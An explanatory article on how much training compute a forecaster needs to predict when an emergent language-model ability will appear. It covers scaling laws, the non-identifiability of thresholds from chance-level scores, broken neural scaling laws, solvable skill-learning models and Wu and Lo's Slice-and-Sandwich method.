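# How much training compute is needed to predict when a language model ability will emerge

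## What does it mean to ask for the least upper bound of training compute?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in text. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that this learning takes. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and they rely on it heavily because models predict text better with more training compute, and the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. Particular abilities improve less regularly. On some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, models do no better than guessing over a wide range of training compute, then improve quickly with somewhat more. A forecaster who has only the weaker models would like to know when the improvement will start, and how much training compute those models must have before the forecast can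 be trusted. The "least upper bound" in the title refers to that amount of compute.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. Running the network forwards on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six. The 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

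Most of this compute goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts that text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average of these values, measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, on the right token.

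A scaling law is an equation that relates such a score to model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Most researchers now use a form that adds together a floor that no amount of scale removes, a term that shrinks as parameters grow, and a term that shrinks as data grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses this form.

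### Emergence

None of this determines what a model can do on a given task. The baseline for a task is the chance level, the score from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four answer options and close to zero when the model must write out a number. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." On a graph of score against training compute, an emergent ability appears as a flat stretch near chance followed by a rise to well above it. The emergence threshold is the training compute at which the rise begins, though it can also be stated as a pretraining loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 2022 definition but notes the objection that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

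Wei and colleagues listed the model in which each of some two dozen abilities first appeared. Three-digit addition and subtraction first appeared in GPT-3, at the 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP calculated above. Above-chance scores on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, first appeared in Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Word in Context result shows how a forecast can go wrong. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, had failed the test when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different architecture. PaLM succeeded without that change, using about eight times as much compute.

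A task's threshold applies only to a particular family of models trained in a particular way. On the same arithmetic problems, Google's LaMDA models rose above chance only at about 10^23 FLOP, several times the compute GPT-3 needed, and Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower the threshold.

### Where the question comes from

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tried to forecast emergence using only models below the threshold. In an appendix, they repeated the forecasts without the strongest of those models. They left to future work "better guidelines as to the least upper bound of training data model log compute" that would still allow a confident prediction of the onset.

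The phrase needs unpacking. "Training data" usually means the text from which a language model learns. Here it means the data points to which the forecaster fits a curve, and each data point is a model, with its training compute and its score. "Log compute" is the scale on which Wu and Lo place the models, M = log10(C / 10^21). A step of 1 in M is a factor of ten in compute, a step of 0.3 is about a factor of two, and M = 1.5 is about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The "upper bound" is the compute of the largest model in the fit, and "least" asks how low that maximum can go before the forecast fails. (In mathematics the least upper bound of a finite set is simply its largest member, so the words taken literally do not express the question.)

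The *fit set* is the set of models the forecaster fits the curve to. The *cutoff* is the training compute of the largest model in the fit set. The *lead* is the training compute at the emergence threshold divided by the cutoff. For example, if the threshold is 10^23 FLOP and the cutoff is 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the lead is 4×, or 0.6 on the scale of M.

The problem is difficult because the cutoff has to lie below the threshold. Wu and Lo point out that earlier forecasting methods usually included models already past the threshold, so they were fitted to part of the rise they were meant to predict.

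### A formal statement

Fix a task, a metric, a family of models and a forecasting method. Let T be the true emergence threshold in FLOP, and let T̂(c) be the threshold that the method predicts from a fit set with cutoff c. Choose a tolerance ε, measured in powers of ten, and an error probability α. A cutoff c is good enough if

P( |log10 T̂(c) − log10 T| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, for example, the prediction must fall within a factor of two of the true threshold at least nine times in ten. The probability accounts for chance variation in which models were available, the random seed of each training run, and the choice of test questions. The *least sufficient cutoff* is the lowest c below T such that c and every higher cutoff below T meet the condition.

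The requirement on higher cutoffs rules out luck. Suppose T is 10^23, and a bad method predicts 10^22 from a low cutoff and 10^24 from a higher one. If its prediction changes smoothly with the cutoff, it will be exactly right at some cutoff in between by chance. A back-test (a trial forecast on a task whose threshold is already known, with the larger models hidden) would record a success at that cutoff. A forecaster facing a new task does not know T, so they cannot identify that cutoff. They can use a rule of the form "any cutoff at least this high will do", but that rule is false if adding a larger model can make the prediction wrong.

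The tolerance ε needs as much care as the cutoff, because a loose tolerance lets a rule with no skill achieve a large lead. Suppose a rule ignores all scores and always predicts a threshold at twice the cutoff. If the models in the fit set are still at chance, the true threshold T lies above the cutoff, so the prediction is within a factor of two of T whenever the cutoff is at least T/4. The rule therefore achieves a lead of 4× at ε = 0.3. In general, predicting 10^ε times the cutoff achieves a lead of 10^(2ε), which is only about 1.6× at ε = 0.1. A reported lead is impressive to the extent that it exceeds 10^(2ε).

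A very small ε does not help either, because T itself is uncertain. Wu and Lo picked their thresholds by eye, at the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, addition with four or five digits first appears in the GPT-3 model trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The next smaller GPT-3 model used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the threshold could lie anywhere between two values that differ by more than a factor of ten, and no forecast can be shown to be more accurate than that.

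When a threshold is stated as a loss, a small error in the loss means a large error in compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, missing the loss by 5% means missing the compute by a factor of about 2.7, though the exact factor depends on the scaling law.

The least sufficient cutoff need not be a single number, because it can change with the tolerances, task, metric and prediction method. A stricter ε or α can raise the cutoff but not lower it. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list for different tasks run from 8.9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a cutoff that suffices for the task with the highest threshold is far above the lowest. Stating results as leads removes some of this variation, but a lead achieved on one task may not carry over to another. A continuous metric, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer,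 captures partial progress that accuracy misses, so smaller models may provide usable information. Two methods applied to the same scores can need different cutoffs, and some methods have no sufficient cutoff because their predictions never settle near T before the models reach it.

### Two things the cutoff does not measure

The cutoff is the compute used to train the largest model in the fit set, and training the whole set can take much more. Lourie and colleagues tested what it takes to fit a scaling law for loss, using small models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, they could see one, but it extrapolated weakly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. If a forecast of emergence required anything similar, the runs at the largest size alone would use up to 256 times the cutoff. Whenever the number of full-length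 runs at the cutoff exceeds the lead, training one model at the threshold and testing it for the ability would have taken less compute.

Other fit sets took much less compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints from a single training run, which are copies of the model saved partway through, so the total pretraining compute was roughly that of the last checkpoint. Wu and Lo trained no models and instead evaluated 56 that other organisations had released, which took several hours to several days per task on two graphics cards. The total compute matters to a developer trying to save money, and the cutoff matters to someone who wants early warning from models that already exist.

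The onset of an ability is also a different thing to predict from the performance that follows it. Snell and colleagues separate the two in a simple formula,

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score at the floor. While L is above E the score stays at B; once L falls below E the score climbs with slope A. E is the emergence threshold, and it is what Snell and colleagues set out to predict, together with a probability distribution over where it might lie. Wu and Lo wanted the later course of the curve as well. A forecast can get E right and A badly wrong, in which case it gives the right date for an ability and a poor idea of how strong the ability will soon be. The least sufficient cutoff as defined above concerns the onset only, and a forecaster who also needs the slope should expect to need at least as high a cutoff, often a higher one.

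### Who needs the answer

Snell and colleagues name three groups that would benefit from predicting when abilities emerge. Developers choose architectures and training data partly for abilities that appear only at scale, and an early estimate saves them expensive experiments, as *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also observes. Policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons. Investors and businesses make commitments that depend on what the next models can do. Evaluators who test models for harmful abilities would benefit too, because a score no better than chance is reassuring only if the model is not close to the threshold where the ability emerges. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that confusion over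 the term "emergence" has often hampered discussions of the subject, including some with members of Congress.

For all of these people, the value of a lead depends on how much time it gives them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× per year. At that pace, a 4× lead at the frontier gives about ten months of warning. The report also cites an estimate that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. Assuming those gains lower emergence thresholds at the same rate, the warning shrinks to between five and seven months.

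Researchers do not yet know whether forecasters can count on any such lead. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, which makes planning difficult. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make them easier to forecast.

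## Why do flat scores from small models not fix the threshold by themselves?

When all the models used to fit a forecast are below the threshold, they all score about as well as guessing. If performance stays exactly at chance until the threshold, these scores give only a lower limit for it. If performance starts to rise earlier, by too little to show on a graph, a large test can detect the rise, but only in models that are already fairly close to the threshold.

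### When performance is exactly flat

The simplest curve with an onset is the bent line that Snell and colleagues use, here with log compute M in place of pretraining loss,

accuracy = g + A × max(0, M − T),

where g is the chance level, T is the emergence threshold on the scale of M, and A is the accuracy gained with each further factor of ten in compute. A model below T has an expected accuracy of g, whatever T and A are. Suppose five models with M between −1 and 1.5 all score about 25% on a test with four answer options. A threshold at M = 1.6 makes those scores exactly as probable as a threshold at M = 3.6, which is a hundred times as much compute. Larger tests and extra small models would only pin down g, which the forecaster knew already. Statisticians call a quantity like T non-identifiable, because different values of it imply the same data.

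Chance-level scores rule out thresholds below the cutoff, so Snell and colleagues sometimes add them to their fits as evidence that emergence has not happened yet. The rest of the forecast comes from what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thought the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and then saw flat scores up to 10^23. The threshold is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^23 and 10^25 on that scale. This gives a median of 10^24 FLOP and a 15% chance that the ability appears within the next doubling of compute, but both numbers depend on the starting range. If that range had ended at 10^27, the median would be 10^25.

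The same reasoning limits every forecasting rule. Suppose the whole fit set scores at chance on two tasks whose thresholds are more than 2ε apart on the log scale, where ε is the tolerance. The data for the two tasks are statistically identical, so a rule's predictions have the same distribution for both. No prediction can fall within ε of both thresholds, so the rule's probabilities of success on the two tasks add up to at most one and cannot both reach 90%. A rule that uses only chance-level scores therefore cannot guarantee a lead above 10^(2ε), or 4× at ε = 0.3, which is no better than a rule with no skill. To do better, the forecaster needs a second signal, or an assumption about the curve's shape or where thresholds tend to fall.

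Some tasks really are this flat. In a parity task, a network must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. A network that uses all but one of the relevant bits does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Dong (2026) proves in *The Kinetics of Training* that no such partial solution can have a lower loss than guessing, so a continuous metric would be as flat as accuracy. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes something similar in the attention head, a component of real language models that moves information from one position in a text to another. In its theory of how a single head learns to copy earlier tokens, the usual form of attention (softmax) starts copying abruptly as training data grow, with no warning signal. A simplified linear form does give a warning, because its fluctuations grow as the transition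 approaches.

The second signal must come from something other than the ordinary score. Fine-tuning the small models on the task can provide one, as can a finer metric on tasks that allow partial credit. Dong instead looked inside the models for a precursor to induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The precursor is an attention head that attends to the previous token, and it forms while induction scores are still flat. Dong fitted a formula to five models from Pythia, a public suite with many saved checkpoints, then used it with the same constants to estimate when induction began in six other models. The median error was about 5% (between 4.4% and 13% under other definitions of the onset). Two hundred randomly chosen heads had no predictive value. The result comes from a single-author preprint on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the method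 depends on knowing which precursor to watch. Researchers understand induction unusually well, but nobody has identified the equivalent head for most abilities that developers or policymakers care about.

### When performance only looks flat

Many curves have no corner. A common choice for accuracy is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = g + A / (1 + exp(−k(M − m))).

Here m is the midpoint of the rise, A is now the total gain, and k sets the steepness. At a distance d below the midpoint, accuracy exceeds chance by A / (1 + exp(kd)), which is close to A × exp(−kd) when d is large. This excess never reaches zero, so in principle even a very small model's accuracy gives some information about m.

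In practice the excess has to stand out from noise. If the forecaster counts a rise as detected when it reaches two standard errors (SE), the greatest distance at which they can expect to detect it is

d ≈ (1/k) × ln(A / (2 × SE)).

Suppose g = 0.25 and A = 0.75, so that accuracy eventually climbs from 25% to 100%, and k = 5 per factor of ten in compute. The middle 80% of that climb takes a 7.6-fold increase in compute. On a test of N questions, the standard error of a score near chance is √(g(1 − g)/N). MMLU, a four-option test of general and professional knowledge that Wu and Lo used, has 14,042 questions, but many tests have a few hundred. Real models also differ for reasons unrelated to compute, such as their training text, so the last row of the table adds one percentage point of scatter between models.

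| Measurement | Smallest detectable rise | Distance below the midpoint | Distance below the point where accuracy is 5 points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 questions | 0.7 points | 0.93 (8.4×) | 0.40 (2.5×) |
| 250 questions | 5.5 points | 0.52 (3.3×) | none |
| 14,042 questions, 1 point of scatter | 2.1 points | 0.71 (5.2×) | 0.18 (1.5×) |

These figures are illustrative, and a different k would change all of them. The last column matters because a lead, as defined earlier, runs from the start of the rise, while the formula gives the lead from its middle. A sigmoid has no exact starting point, but someone reading a graph might place it about five percentage points above chance. From that point, the full MMLU gives a lead of only 2.5×, and a 250-question test gives none.

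More precise measurement extends the reach slowly, because the standard error (SE) is inside the logarithm. Halving it takes four times as many questions and extends the reach by a factor of 1.4 in compute, so a tenfold extension would take about 22,000 times as many. Scatter between models also limits the reach, however long the test is. With one point of scatter, an infinitely long test would raise the 5.2× in the table only to 5.3×. The actual scatter may be larger, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that on many tasks models of the same size either solve the task or fail it entirely, depending on the random seed.

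Detecting the rise is also much easier than locating its midpoint. Suppose the largest model in the fit set scores 0.7 points above chance on MMLU, a barely detectable excess. The midpoint is then at 2.9× that model's compute if k is 10, 8.4× if k is 5, and 35× if k is 3. To measure k, the forecaster needs a second model with a visible excess, but with k = 5, a model with half the compute has an excess 4.5 times smaller, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Even if k is known to be 5, the tail does not separate A from m. A task on which models will level off at 50% accuracy has the same tail as one on which they will reach 100%, if its midpoint is at 1.7 times less compute.

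Wu and Lo's results show the difficulty in real data. As a baseline, they fitted a sigmoid to the accuracy of models below the threshold. On MMLU, the fitted curve missed the coming rise. On a set of arithmetic problems, it gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. Their own method predicted the rises better, which they attribute to its additional assumptions about the curve's shape.

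### Broken Neural Scaling Laws

A sigmoid is only one guess about the shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a much more flexible family of curves and used it to ask how far below a sharp change a forecaster can stop. Their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ),

where y is a score such as error or loss, x is whatever the developer scales up (compute, parameters or data), and the product has one factor for each i from 1 to n. With n = 0 the formula reduces to an ordinary power law that levels off at a. If both axes are logarithmic and a is subtracted, a power law is a straight line. Each factor in the product bends the line once, and Caballero and colleagues call the bend a *break*. The constant dᵢ gives the position of the break, cᵢ gives the change in slope, and fᵢ gives its sharpness, with smaller values for sharper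 breaks. On a public set of language tasks, this formula extrapolated most accurately in 75% of cases, against 10% for the next best of four older formulas.

An emergent ability corresponds to a flat stretch at the guessing score (c₀ = 0) followed by a sharp break. With a single break at d, the improvement over guessing well below the break is roughly b·c·f·(x/d)^(1/f). Halving x divides that improvement by four if f is 0.5, and by about a thousand if f is 0.1. As f approaches zero, the improvement disappears and the curve becomes exactly flat until it turns abruptly at d. Whether small models improve enough over guessing to be useful for forecasting therefore depends on f, which the forecaster would have to estimate from the same nearly flat scores.

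Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of their formula on four-digit addition. They trained a single-block transformer on between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve has a break at around 415 examples, where it passes from one power law to a steeper one. They could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as at the break. To see how much of this was due to noise, they repeated the test with noise-free points computed from the fitted curve, and the requirement fell to 415 examples, the size at the break. Measured in examples, the lead was therefore below 1× in the real runs and about 1× with the noise-free points, but this does not convert directly into a lead in compute.

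Caballero and colleagues conclude that a sharp break sets a minimum size for the largest fitted point, even with infinitely many training runs. They add that no existing method can extrapolate past a further sharp break that lies far enough beyond the fitted points. This second limit applies to any forecast, even one that already looks successful, because within the fitted range a distant sharp break multiplies the curve by almost exactly one and so can't be detected.

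The claim about infinitely many runs holds in practice but not strictly in principle, because any two curves of this family that agree perfectly over some stretch must agree everywhere. Perfect measurements from below the break would therefore determine the whole curve. The simulation probably failed because of limited numerical precision. If f were 0.01, the term (x/d)^(1/f) would be about 3 × 10^(−16) at a point 30% below the break, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. A forecaster whose scores are uncertain by half a percentage point has far less precision than the curve-fitting program had.

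A follow-up, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size and training steps. The paper tests it on a small network learning the parity of 4 bits out of 40, a task that shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The extended formula extrapolated this curve accurately, even from a small number of fitted points. But a noise-free simulation led to the same condition as before, that the fitted points must come sufficiently close to each break. The points' position seems to matter more than their number. A forecaster can move closer to a break by training a small network for longer or by enlarging it, but both require more compute.

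Flat scores also make it hard to choose the number of breaks in the curve. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few of the fitted points and keeping the number of breaks that predicts them best. If every fitted model scores at chance, a flat line predicts the held-out scores as well as any other curve, so the procedure gives no reason to include a break and the forecast is that the ability will never emerge. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects more generally to methods that return a single best curve, since extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A distribution over many possible curves would represent that uncertainty better, but for exactly flat scores it would only return the forecaster's prior beliefs about where breaks fall.

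### Can theory or other tasks supply the missing assumption?

Forecasters usually have more information than the flat scores. They know about other tasks, and they may have a theory of how networks acquire skills. The simplest way to use other tasks is to assume that a new threshold will fall somewhere among the known ones, but this does not narrow the range much, because the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed differ by a factor of about 28,000. To make a useful forecast, forecasters need a way to relate one task's threshold to another's.

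Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, found such a connection in an artificial setting. Their network learns five parity tasks, which they call skills. Part of the input tells the network which skill to apply, and each skill depends on its own three bits out of 32. The skills differ in how often they occur in the training data, with the k-th most common having a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). In place of the network, Nam and colleagues analyse a simplified model that already contains each skill as a ready-made function and only has to learn how strongly to use it. The strength of each skill is a product of two adjustable numbers. Growth in one speeds up growth in the other, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates. The exact solution is a sigmoid in training time t:

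Rₖ/S = 1 / (1 + (S/Rₖ(0) − 1) × exp(−2η·pₖ·S·t)).

Here Rₖ is the strength of skill k, Rₖ(0) is its initial value, S is the full strength, η is the learning rate and pₖ is the skill's frequency. If all skills start equally weak, their curves differ only in pₖ. A skill that occurs half as often follows the same curve at half the speed, so its onset comes twice as late. The onset of skill k is then proportional to k^(α+1).

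A real network has to learn each parity function itself, which slows it down. Nam and colleagues captured the delay with one constant, which they set by training a two-layer network on a single skill. The calibrated formula then predicted when the other four skills would emerge in a network that was learning all five. In this experiment α was 0.6, so the fifth skill should emerge about 13 times later than the first. Compute grows in proportion to training time for a network of fixed size, so a forecaster who stopped soon after the first skill appeared would have a lead of roughly 13× on the fifth, well above the 4× that flat scores alone can guarantee at a tolerance of a factor of two. A transformer trained on the same kind of data with α = 0.9 also followed the predicted power law. Evidently, a forecaster can predict when a task will emerge despite its flat scores if a good theory links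 it to a task that has already emerged.

The forecaster must know how often the skill occurs, which is difficult. Nam and colleagues set the frequencies themselves in their experiment, but for ordinary text, researchers have trouble even defining what counts as one skill. If the frequency estimate is off by a factor of two, the predicted onset is too. The inverse relation between frequency and learning time also depends on the training algorithm. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it makes sense only for plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers of large language models mostly use Adam or related algorithms. The same paper compares several solvable models of skill learning and finds that they give different predictions for how loss scales with training steps and model size, so a forecaster would also have to choose between them.

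The assumption that skills are independent is even stronger. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying such models, says that Nam and colleagues' model assumes the skill functions exist in advance and are mutually exclusive, so no input uses two of them. But adding three-digit numbers plausibly builds on adding single digits and carrying. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly says that the wider theory of language ability as a collection of separate skills leaves the dependencies between them largely unexplored. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent complex interactions between skills, and they leave tests on language to later work.

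Some of the discrepancies appear even in the artificial setting. When Nam and colleagues varied the amount of data instead of the training time, the network's skills emerged more abruptly, and so with less warning, than the formula predicted. When they varied the size of the network, the results differed widely between runs, because some networks used their few neurons to learn a rare skill before a common one. The theory is therefore least dependable when the fit set consists of separately trained models of different sizes.

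Theory may eventually predict thresholds better for mechanisms that researchers can identify inside language models. For the copying head, *Phase Transitions in Attention* calculates how much data the transition requires, even in the softmax case, where no observable quantity gives a warning. It suggests that this result could form the basis of a scaling law, but so far the calculation covers only one head performing one task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a review of deep learning theory, still lists as an open problem whether researchers can forecast an emergence threshold from small-scale results and internal variables.

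## How low could the cutoff go in the study that posed the question?

Models can score at chance on a whole test while their answers to individual questions change a lot. Wu and Lo's method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses these changes as a second signal. It sorts the questions of a multiple-choice test by difficulty, extrapolates the scores on easy and hard questions separately, and combines the two curves into a forecast. Wu and Lo tried it on three tests, first with all the models below the threshold and then without the largest of them. The longest lead they tried was about 2.5×.

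### Scoring the probability of the right answer

On a multiple-choice question, accuracy registers only whether the model gives the right option more probability than any other. The Brier score, a standard alternative, registers smaller changes. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. It therefore depends partly on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options, and Wu and Lo saw no reason to prefer one division to another. They kept only the term for the right option and reversed the sign, so that higher is better:

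score = −(1/K) × Σₜ (pₜ − 1)².

K is the number of questions, and pₜ is the probability of the right option on question t as a share of the probability of all the listed options:

pₜ = P(right option) / Σ P(each listed option).

A perfect model scores 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.75², or about −0.56. A model that puts all its probability on a random option scores −0.75 on average. Both have an accuracy of 25%, so the score can fall just because a model guesses more confidently.

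Dividing by the total probability of the listed options also removes score changes that come from learning the expected form of an answer without learning the answer. Suppose a small model gives 2% to each of the four options and the other 92% to text that is not an option. A larger model that has learned only the form might give 20% to each option. Without the division, the small model scores −0.96 and the larger one scores −0.64. With the division, both score −0.56.

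Wu and Lo compared the two versions in an appendix. The version without the division changes more smoothly with compute, which should make it easier to extrapolate, but it follows accuracy less closely. On Persian-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions in Persian, its correlation with accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the version they adopted. Some of the extra smoothness may come from models learning the answer format, which would be of little help in predicting when they will start answering correctly.

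### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

The 56 models came from 19 families, including Pythia, Llama, Falcon and BLOOM. Wu and Lo measured each question's difficulty by the average score of all the models below the emergence threshold. They then sorted the questions by this average and split them into equal groups. With ten groups, each holds about 1,400 of MMLU's questions.

As compute grows, the score on the hardest questions falls and then rises (U-shaped scaling). The score on the easiest questions rises, falls and then rises again, which Wu and Lo call an inverted U followed by steady improvement. The groups in between change gradually from one pattern to the other. Below the emergence threshold, gains in some groups roughly cancel losses in others, so the overall score hardly moves. At about the threshold, the score on the easy questions starts its second rise. The hard questions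 are improving by then too, so the overall score climbs quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* cites a similar effect as a general reason to plot easy and hard examples separately before calling an ability emergent.

The finer score would not have been enough without the grouping. On MMLU and the arithmetic problems, the overall score still stagnates and then jumps, much as accuracy does. It is noticeably smoother only on Persian-QA. Wu and Lo found the same opposing trends on three other tests that show emergent abilities, although they forecast results for only the first three in their main experiments.

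### Why the curves might bend

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo borrow an explanation from earlier research on tasks where larger models do worse. Such a task may contain a simpler "distractor" task that models learn first and that leads them to the wrong answer. Their example from MMLU begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The right answer is D, "cold to hot without external energy". Models below M = 1.5 gave D an average probability of 18%, less than any other option. They gave 29% to C, "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had used "does" instead of "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation will do worse than random guessing.

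Overlooking the negation does not explain why the models also gave 29% to B, "cold to hot ever", making it as popular as C. B is wrong because a refrigerator moves heat from cold to hot using external energy, so a model could read the negation correctly and still choose B.

For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, a pattern in which a neural network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. The usual explanation is that medium-sized networks fit the noise in their training data, while for larger ones many solutions fit the data and training finds better ones. The curve for the easy questions has the same shape upside down. But similar shapes can have different causes, and it is unclear why overfitting should affect the easy questions of a test and not the hard ones. Wu and Lo offer both accounts only as possible explanations.

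A U-shape can also come from averaging over training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small networks on a counting task. As the networks became wider, the average accuracy across all runs fell and then rose, while the runs that succeeded improved steadily. The average fell because of a change in how often runs succeeded. Organisations usually release one model of each size, so a forecaster with public models cannot easily separate the two effects.

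The grouping may also contribute. If the smallest models spread their probability almost evenly, they score about −0.56 on every question, and the groups hardly differ. Somewhat larger models prefer certain answers, often the same ones. Questions then go into the easy group if the shared preference happens to be right and into the hard group if it happens to be wrong, so the two curves move apart even if no model has learned anything relevant. One of Wu and Lo's easy questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models gave 44% probability to the first option (90% of Americans), 30% to the second (70%), 17% to the third (50%) and 9% to the fourth (30%). The first option is right, but a habit of favoring the first option or the largest number would produce the same ranking.

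The curves would come back together if the largest models in the fit set had different preferences from the typical model used to define the groups. Grouping could therefore cause some of the bending below the threshold, but it could not make every group improve above the threshold. A forecaster could measure the effect by replacing the answer key with random answers, sorting the questions again and checking whether the curves still bend.

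### From two curves to a forecast

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo used three groups instead of ten, because larger groups are less noisy. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only the models below the emergence threshold.
2. Work out each question's difficulty from those models and divide the questions into three equal groups. Each group has about 4,700 questions on MMLU, 5,000 on arithmetic and 350 on Persian-QA.
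3. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 in log compute M to the scores on the easy group, and one of degree 2 to the scores on the hard group. The middle group is not used.
4. Extend both curves past the threshold and take their average. (The overall score lies between the two, hence the "sandwich".)
5. Fit a straight line that relates accuracy to score among the models below the threshold, and use it to convert the average curve into accuracy.
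6. Add a constant so that the average predicted accuracy of the fitted models equals their actual average.

The forecast depends heavily on the degrees of the polynomials. A polynomial of degree 2 has one turn, so once it turns upwards it keeps rising faster and faster. This suits the hard questions, whose scores start to recover before the threshold. Scores on the easy questions start their second rise at about the threshold, so the fit set shows the first rise and the fall but little or none of the recovery. A curve of degree 2 fitted to those points can only keep falling, whereas a curve of degree 3 can turn upwards again and one of degree 5 can turn up to four times. An odd degree therefore allows for an upturn that the forecaster expects but has not yet seen, and where the upturn comes depends on the exact curvature of the last few points.

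The conversion from score to accuracy also works only if models above the threshold divide their probability among the wrong options in much the same way as those below it. A model that gives the right option 40% scores −0.36 whether it gives the three others 20% each, and so answers correctly, or gives one of them 60%, and so answers wrongly. The conversion worked well on the three tests, where Wu and Lo found an almost linear relation between score and accuracy that also held for the larger models.

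When the fit included every model below the threshold, the forecasts matched the general shape of the rises. The separate curves for easy and hard questions were less accurate. On MMLU, the fit was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones, so the errors partly cancelled in the average. On Persian-QA, the curve for the hard questions was also too low.

Slice-and-Sandwich still beat the sigmoid baseline on MMLU and arithmetic, but Wu and Lo do not say in their text how the two methods compare on Persian-QA. The sigmoid used only overall accuracy, while Slice-and-Sandwich used a finer score, separate groups and a more flexible curve, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the grouping.

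### Lowering the cutoff

In those forecasts, the fit set included models up to the threshold, so the lead was about 1×. Wu and Lo lowered the cutoff by 0.2 and then by 0.4 on the scale of M to see how much the forecasts depended on the strongest models. The table converts the cutoffs to training compute.

| Test | Cutoff at the threshold (lead about 1×) | Lowered by 0.2 (lead 1.6×) | Lowered by 0.4 (lead 2.5×) |
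|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | M = 1.5, or 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP | M = 1.3, or 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP | M = 1.1, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Arithmetic | M = 1.8, or 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP | M = 1.6, or 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP | M = 1.4, or 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Persian-QA | M = 2.3, or 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | M = 2.1, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | M = 1.9, or 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP |

The forecasts mostly held, but the exceptions depended on the degree of the curve for the easy questions. On MMLU, degree 5 failed at the cutoff of 1.3. On Persian-QA, a degree-3 curve was too flat even with the full fit set, and it became flatter as the cutoff fell. Neither degree suited all three tests, and a forecaster with only the weaker models has no obvious way to choose between them.

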